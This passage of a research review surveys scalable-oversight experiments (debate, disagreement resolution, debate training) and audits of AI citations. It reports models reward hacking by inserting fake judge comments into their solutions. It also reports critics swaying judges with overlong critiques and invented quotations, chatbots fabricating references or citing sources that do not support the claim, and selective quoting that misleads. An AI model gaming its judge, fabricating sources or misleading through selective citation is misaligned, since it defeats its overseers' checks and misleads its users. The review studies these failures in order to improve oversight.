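Only the improvement in the second row was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. That improvement probably overstates the benefit, because the group started below 50 percent and would have improved even by guessing. The difference between the group's final score and the score of the people with one adviser could also be due to chance. But accuracy rose in all four groups that read a debate, from an average of about 49 percent to 58 percent, which makes a moderate benefit plausible.

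Accuracy stayed at about 62 percent after people discussed the debate with others. Combining people's separate judgments worked better. When Carro and colleagues formed groups and gave more weight to confident members' votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. This requires several people per question, so it costs much more than using a single judge.

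The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after a debate, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Most models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the researchers also told half the judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and the other half to hold a false one. With these assigned beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 10 percentage points and GPT-4o by 7, close to the average gain for people. Three other commercial models showed no clear change.

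The contrast in the paper's title is too strong, because people were revising beliefs they actually held, while the models had instructions to speak from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its false belief may just have been playing its role.

Adding more model judges did not reliably help. In groups of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer during discussion 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In groups that mixed different models, the rates were 11.1 percent for correct answers and 27.8 percent for wrong ones. The mixed groups also had varied demographic personas, so the mixture of models may not account for all of the improvement.

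### Advisers who can change their minds

Debaters usually have to keep defending their side even if the opponent convinces them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models that disagree about a question look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. After each turn, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge sees the whole discussion, which ends when the models agree or after a fixed number of turns.

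The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. The table shows the average over two pairs of advisers, two weak judges and three sets of questions.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge with two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
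| The more accurate adviser, without a judge | 64.6% |

After a debate, the judges did no better than if they had picked one of the two original answers at random, which would have been correct half the time because one answer was always right. They did better when each adviser made its case separately, so having the advisers answer each other lowered the judges' accuracy. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that a critic helped in a way that a second independent adviser didn't. The results may differ because their critic was free to agree with a correct answer, while Jiang and colleagues' debaters had to defend their first answer whatever they heard.

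Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations, but the improvement did not come from better checking by the judge. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. The method's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on the advisers, and the judge offered almost no protection when both settled on the wrong answer.

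An overseer who knew which adviser was usually better could have done slightly better by always following it. She could learn which one to follow by testing both on questions with known answers, though the better adviser may differ by subject. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are honest. A dishonest adviser could mislead the judge just by persuading the other adviser.

### Training against a critic

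A judge's mistakes become more serious when a model can learn to exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model's judgments provide the reward. In ordinary RLAIF, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong, and the judge's decision rewarded one side at the other's expense. The same model learned to be both solver and critic.

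Without a critic, the model learned to insert fake comments from the judge into its solutions. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 to 500 words, and its verdicts became less accurate. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one, compared with 77.3 percent when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward. After the peak, accuracy stayed near that level with a critic but fell without one. A developer who has no correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so this stability matters more than the 2-point difference in peak accuracy.

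In early experiments with no length limit, the critic also learned to win almost every time by swaying the judge with very long critiques. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though some errors may take more than that to explain. When they weakened the judge by not letting it reason before its verdict, the critic made up quotations from the solution. A simple program like the one Khan and colleagues used for stories could have caught these.

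With this weakened judge, a rebuttal from the first model improved the judge's verdicts and the model's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found no such benefit, but they did no training. They point out that arguments that don't change a verdict might still help a model learn. A single independent critique may also be less useful in training. When Kenton and colleagues used a critic that didn't learn alongside the first model, the results were no better than without a critic.

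Debate training also took more steps to reach its best accuracy, partly because only half of the training examples taught the model to solve problems.

### How the designs differ from the theory

The studies differ in several ways that make their results hard to compare.

| Study | What the judge saw | How the models got their sides | Limits or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Arguments and marked quotations, but not the story | Assigned, one right and one wrong | 900 words per debate |
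| Elasky and colleagues | The problem, the answer and the arguments | The proposer gave its own answer, and the critic chose whether to agree | Tokens, dollars and minutes per task |
| Carro and colleagues | Two statements and the arguments | Assigned, one right and one wrong | 100 words per turn |
| Jiang and colleagues | The question and the discussion | Each began with its own answer | Up to five turns |
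| Kenton and colleagues | The problem, the solution and a critique | The critic gained if the judge rejected the solution | Training steps, and up to 150 words per critique |

In all five studies, the judge read the whole exchange instead of a single disputed step. For the larger Qwen pairing, a full debate used about 60,000 tokens per problem, almost three times as many as judging the answer alone. These experiments show that an opponent can make a judge more accurate, but they don't show the reduction in checking effort that the theory predicts. To measure that reduction, researchers could show people only the disputed step of a long task and compare how long they take with how long it takes to check the whole answer.

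The theory also assumes that the judge can settle the disputed step correctly. A judge can get that step wrong even when the critic has narrowed the question to one case, as the judge who invented a special rule for the input 0 did. Kenton and colleagues found a related problem when they used the correct answers to train a critic to convince the judge of the truth. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn how to persuade the judge.

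None of the five studies tested the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw that an honest opponent can't find. A test would need long arguments and a debater skilled enough to hide flaws in them.

These experiments also provide little evidence about models whose goals favor deception. Khan and colleagues warn that training had inclined their debaters toward honesty. Kenton and colleagues instructed their model to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode the instruction, probably because solving the problems correctly was an easier way to win. Training might not stop deception so easily in a model whose own goals favored deceiving the judge.

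## Audits of the sources that AI systems cite

The debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment could quote from only one story, so a program could verify every quotation. Chatbots and AI search engines can cite anything on the web, usually with a link after a sentence. Readers can easily check the sentence by following the link if the page exists and they can find the relevant passage.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, carried out an early audit of such links. They put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write their own answers, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, and had people compare the answers with the cited pages. They used two measures:

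- Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts if the statement's citations support all of it together and none does so alone.

Suppose an answer makes three statements and supports each with one good citation, but also includes five irrelevant citations. Its recall is 100 percent and its precision is 37.5 percent. Both measures are necessary because an engine could raise its recall by citing every page on the internet.

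On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of the engines' sentences (recall), and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). One answer stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, but the NASA page it linked to reported only that the telescope had confirmed its first such planet. People tended to find answers more useful when the citations were less accurate, though a pattern across only four engines is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues suspect that some engines copied text from the cited pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

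Neither measure covers whether a page is reliable or whether the engine used it. A citation can therefore fail in four ways:

- The source does not exist.
- The source exists but does not say what the answer claims.
- The source says it but is unreliable.
- The source supports the answer, but the model did not use it.

The first three weaken the evidence for the answer. The fourth matters only to an overseer who wants to know how the model reached its answer.

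### Sources that do not exist

In 2023, a New York court sanctioned a lawyer who had submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Language models still invent references when they have to write them from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. A program looked up each title in four databases and found no matching paper for 55.4 percent of the 24,518 responses. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 percent.

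Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2 percent, but it declined to answer about half the time and invented 21.3 percent of the references when it did answer. Even when models named a real paper with a working identifier, they gave the right authors only about half the time, often inventing the names after the first author's.

Access to a search tool solves most of this problem. In *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), AI agents answered open biomedical questions using research databases, and only 0.7 percent of their 4,863 citations led to no source. Links to ordinary web pages are less reliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and agents that could search the web. Depending on the system, 3 to 13 percent of the links failed and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large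 archive of old web pages. Most of these links probably pointed to pages that had never existed.

A program can easily catch this failure. Rao and colleagues wrote one in 83 lines of code and let three models use it to correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model ran the check but kept proposing links that had already failed it.

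The program could not classify 10 to 20 percent of the links, often because a site blocked automated visitors. When the team opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89 percent led to a live or blocked page. A more serious limit is that a model can pass the check by replacing a dead link with any live one. Rao and colleagues did not measure whether the new pages supported the answers.

Agreement between models can also filter out invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) covers 69,557 citations from ten models and reports that keeping only references cited by at least three models raised accuracy from 16.5 to 95.6 percent. But this filter also discards real papers that only one model cites, and looking up the title is a more direct check.

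### Real sources that do not support the claim

In one of Jeong's examples, a model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91 percent effective and cited a paper by its PubMed ID. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the right trial, but the ID belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. A program that only checks whether the ID exists would accept this citation.

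In Jeong's audit, citations that did not support their claim were much more common than invented papers. One AI judge rated 15.9 percent of the working citations as unsupportive, and a judge from another model family rated 10.6 percent that way.

Support was weaker still in longer reports. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep-research agents, which search the web many times and then write a report with links. A program paired each sentence with its links, and an AI judge compared the sentence with the linked page. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the cited statements.

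The researchers also varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make. The table shows the percentage of cited statements that the pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

More than 92 percent of the links still worked and were on topic at every setting, so a reader who only glanced at the pages would not have noticed the decline. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

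The scoring may exaggerate the problem. When several sentences had no link of their own, the program assigned them the next link in the passage, which the model may not have meant to cover all of them. The judge also counted statements it was unsure about as unsupported. If longer reports have more sentences per link, the way the program assigned links could also explain part of the decline.

Two audits, one of medical answers and one of news answers, relied more on human experts. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used an AI system to check answers to common health questions and had doctors assess the results independently. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged answers about current affairs in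 14 languages. The table compares these audits with the others.

| Audit | Sample | Who judged support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1,450 queries to each of four search engines | People | 74.5% of citations supported their statement |
| Wu and colleagues | 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models | AI system, with assessments by doctors | About 30% of statements unsupported for GPT-4o with web search |
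| EBU | 2,709 answers from four free chatbots | Journalists | 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems |
| Onweller and colleagues | Reports by 14 models, using 130 queries | AI judge, calibrated by people | 39 to 77% of cited statements supported for leading models |
| Jeong | 4,863 citations by biomedical agents | Two AI judges | 10.6 or 15.9% of working citations did not support the claim |

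These figures do not show a trend, because the audits used different questions and counted different things. If each statement in a ten-statement answer has a 5 percent chance of being unsupported, the answer has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported statement. The journalists' figure also includes answers with no sources, and it depends heavily on Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 15 to 24 percent for the other three products. All the audits predate the newest models, which may do better. But in every audit, a working link was far from a guarantee that the page supported the claim.

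### Sources that support the claim but are unreliable

In the broadcasters' study, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini answered with remarks from a satirical Radio France programme, which would have been an unsuitable source even if quoted and linked correctly. It also altered a quotation, and its link led to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information.

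A program can check cited links against a list of outlets the overseer has ruled out. This would help with cases like the one in Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), where researchers found chatbots citing a source already under sanctions. A list won't filter out a satirical programme on a respected station, and a source's reliability also depends on the claim it is cited for. A manufacturer's website is good evidence of a drug's price but weaker evidence of its safety. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which covers health information, recommends considering a source's study design, date, population and institutional authority. Judging these usually takes a reader who knows the subject.

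### Sources that the model did not use

A system can write an answer first and look for sources afterwards, in which case the sources may be excellent evidence for the answer but can't have influenced it. Topaz and colleagues designed their test this way, so the passages already existed when the models supplied the references. Readers can't tell from a source whether a model relied on it, and none of the audits in the table measured whether models relied on the sources they cited.

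An overseer can test whether an answer required the cited sources by removing sources and re-running the model. The quickest test is to remove them all at once. If the model gives the same answer, none of them was necessary, perhaps because the model had learned the fact in training. It may still have used them the first time.

If the answer changes, the overseer can remove one source at a time, which takes 20 runs for 20 sources. This fails when two sources contain the same fact, as with the debt figure in the loan file. Testing every pair would take another 190 runs.

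Removing a random half of the sources in each run is more efficient. Suppose sources A and B both contain the decisive fact. The answer never changes in runs that include A, but it changes in about half of the runs without A, because B is also missing from half of those. For an irrelevant source, the answer changes in about a quarter of the runs whether or not the source is present. In 40 runs, A and B would both be missing about ten times, which is usually enough to distinguish them from irrelevant sources.

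A method called ContextCite removes random sets of sentences from the material a model was given, measures how likely the model remains to give its original answer, and estimates how much each sentence influenced that answer. A few dozen runs can be enough for a long document if only a few sentences matter. But the method requires access to the model's probabilities, which most chatbot users don't have. Someone who can see only the answers would have to repeat each run to distinguish the effect of the removed sentences from ordinary variation.

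These tests are harder to run on deep-research agents. If the overseer removes a page, the agent may search again and find another with the same information. She could save everything the agent read and re-run only the writing step, but then she would not learn how a source influenced later searches.

### Exact quotations and links to passages

A model can make its sources easier to check by quoting the words that support its claim. A program can then search the source for the quotation, as in the bank statement example, and reject it if it doesn't match. This check would have caught Gemini's altered quotation from Radio France. *Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a requirement that models processing biomedical texts give, with each decision, a quotation that a program can check.

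The system can also link to a passage instead of a whole page. Onweller and colleagues mention an Anthropic feature for developers that identifies the exact characters in a source document that a statement refers to. The reader still has to decide whether the passage supports the statement, but she doesn't have to search for the passage, which saved people time in Irons and colleagues' experiment. Since web pages can change or disappear, the system should save a copy of what it cited.

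Splitting an answer into separate claims, each with its own source, shows which words each citation has to support. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) recommends this for deep-research agents and argues that checking must require little enough effort to be practical on a large scale. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* cites a randomised study in which doctors trusted recommendations in this format substantially more than those with traditional explanations. However, higher trust is an improvement only if the recommendations are right or the doctors notice when they are wrong.

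### How often people check

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Because this figure is self-reported, it doesn't show what share of citations users open. Some professionals are more careful. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a doctor said they used Perplexity because it gives sources they could check.

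In scientific publishing, even experts often skip the very easy check of whether a reference exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references from scientific papers and measured how far the share they could not find had risen above its level before ChatGPT. They estimate that language models added about 147,000 non-existent references in 2025. Of the non-existent references in bioRxiv preprints that journals later published, 85.3 percent remained in the published versions.

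Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports that Topaz's team identified 4,046 fake references in about three years of biomedical papers, far fewer than the roughly 8,100 that Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same archive in one month. The figures probably differ mainly because Topaz's team counted individual fakes, while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess that may include other kinds of untraceable references. Under either method, the number rose sharply as AI writing tools spread.

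*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) estimates that a program can look up a PubMed number in under 10 seconds. A person needs about 2 to 5 minutes to find a paper from its author and year and confirm that it supports the claim. One of the deep-research agents in Rao and colleagues' audit averaged 113 links per question. Even at 2 minutes each, checking them all would take almost four hours. A developer can run the automated lookup on every answer, but few readers will manually check more than a handful of links.

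### Whether a program can judge support

AI judges can read far more sources than people can. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an earlier version of Wu and colleagues' study, reports that its AI judge agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88 percent of the time. On a broader test that Onweller and colleagues cite, an older model trained for the task scored about 80 percent.

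Suppose a checker is right 88 percent of the time for both good and bad citations, and 100 of 1,000 citations are bad. It flags 88 of the bad ones and misses 12. It also flags 108 of the 900 good ones. A person who reads only the 196 flagged citations reads about a fifth of the total, and only 1.5 percent of the unflagged citations are bad, compared with 10 percent of the full set. The checker is therefore useful for deciding which citations to read, but less suitable for rejecting them automatically, because more than half of the citations it flags are good.

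The same errors can distort an audit. If only 5 percent of citations were bad, this checker would flag 15.8 percent of all citations. An audit that relies on an AI judge should therefore also report how often the judge agrees with people, separately for good and bad citations. Jeong's two judges may have had different error rates from this checker, but their results differed from each other, which shows that the choice of judge matters.

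If developers train a model to satisfy the checker, the model may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, as Kirchner and colleagues' provers did. People would therefore have to keep reading a random sample of the citations that pass.

### True quotations that mislead

A model can pass every check described so far by quoting reliable sources accurately but selectively. If 20 trials test a drug that doesn't work, and each has a 5 percent chance of a favourable result by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one looks favourable. A model that quotes only that trial cites a real source, quotes it exactly and makes a claim that the quotation supports.

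*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) reports that AI search engines and deep-research agents often gave one-sided answers to debatable questions. The deep-research agents were less overconfident but still highly one-sided. The broadcasters' study found that 14 percent of answers had significant problems with missing context. Neither result shows that the models meant to mislead, but the effect on readers may be the same.

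This is a strong objection to using citation precision as the main score, because a model can raise its precision by citing only evidence that supports its answer. Citation recall doesn't fix this, since it covers only the statements the model chose to make. A second model can search for opposing quotations, as in a debate, but the reader then has to weigh the two sides.

Selective quotation is easier to detect when the overseer has a complete list of the relevant documents. If the lender holds 12 monthly bank statements, she can require the model to quote the loan repayments from each one, and a program can confirm that no month is missing. A single payment of €1,080 in March would stand out among repayments of €300. For a medical question, she could fix the search terms in advance and require a result from every trial the search finds. She rarely has such a list for the open web, so she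 can check the quotations in an answer much more easily than she can find what the answer omitted.
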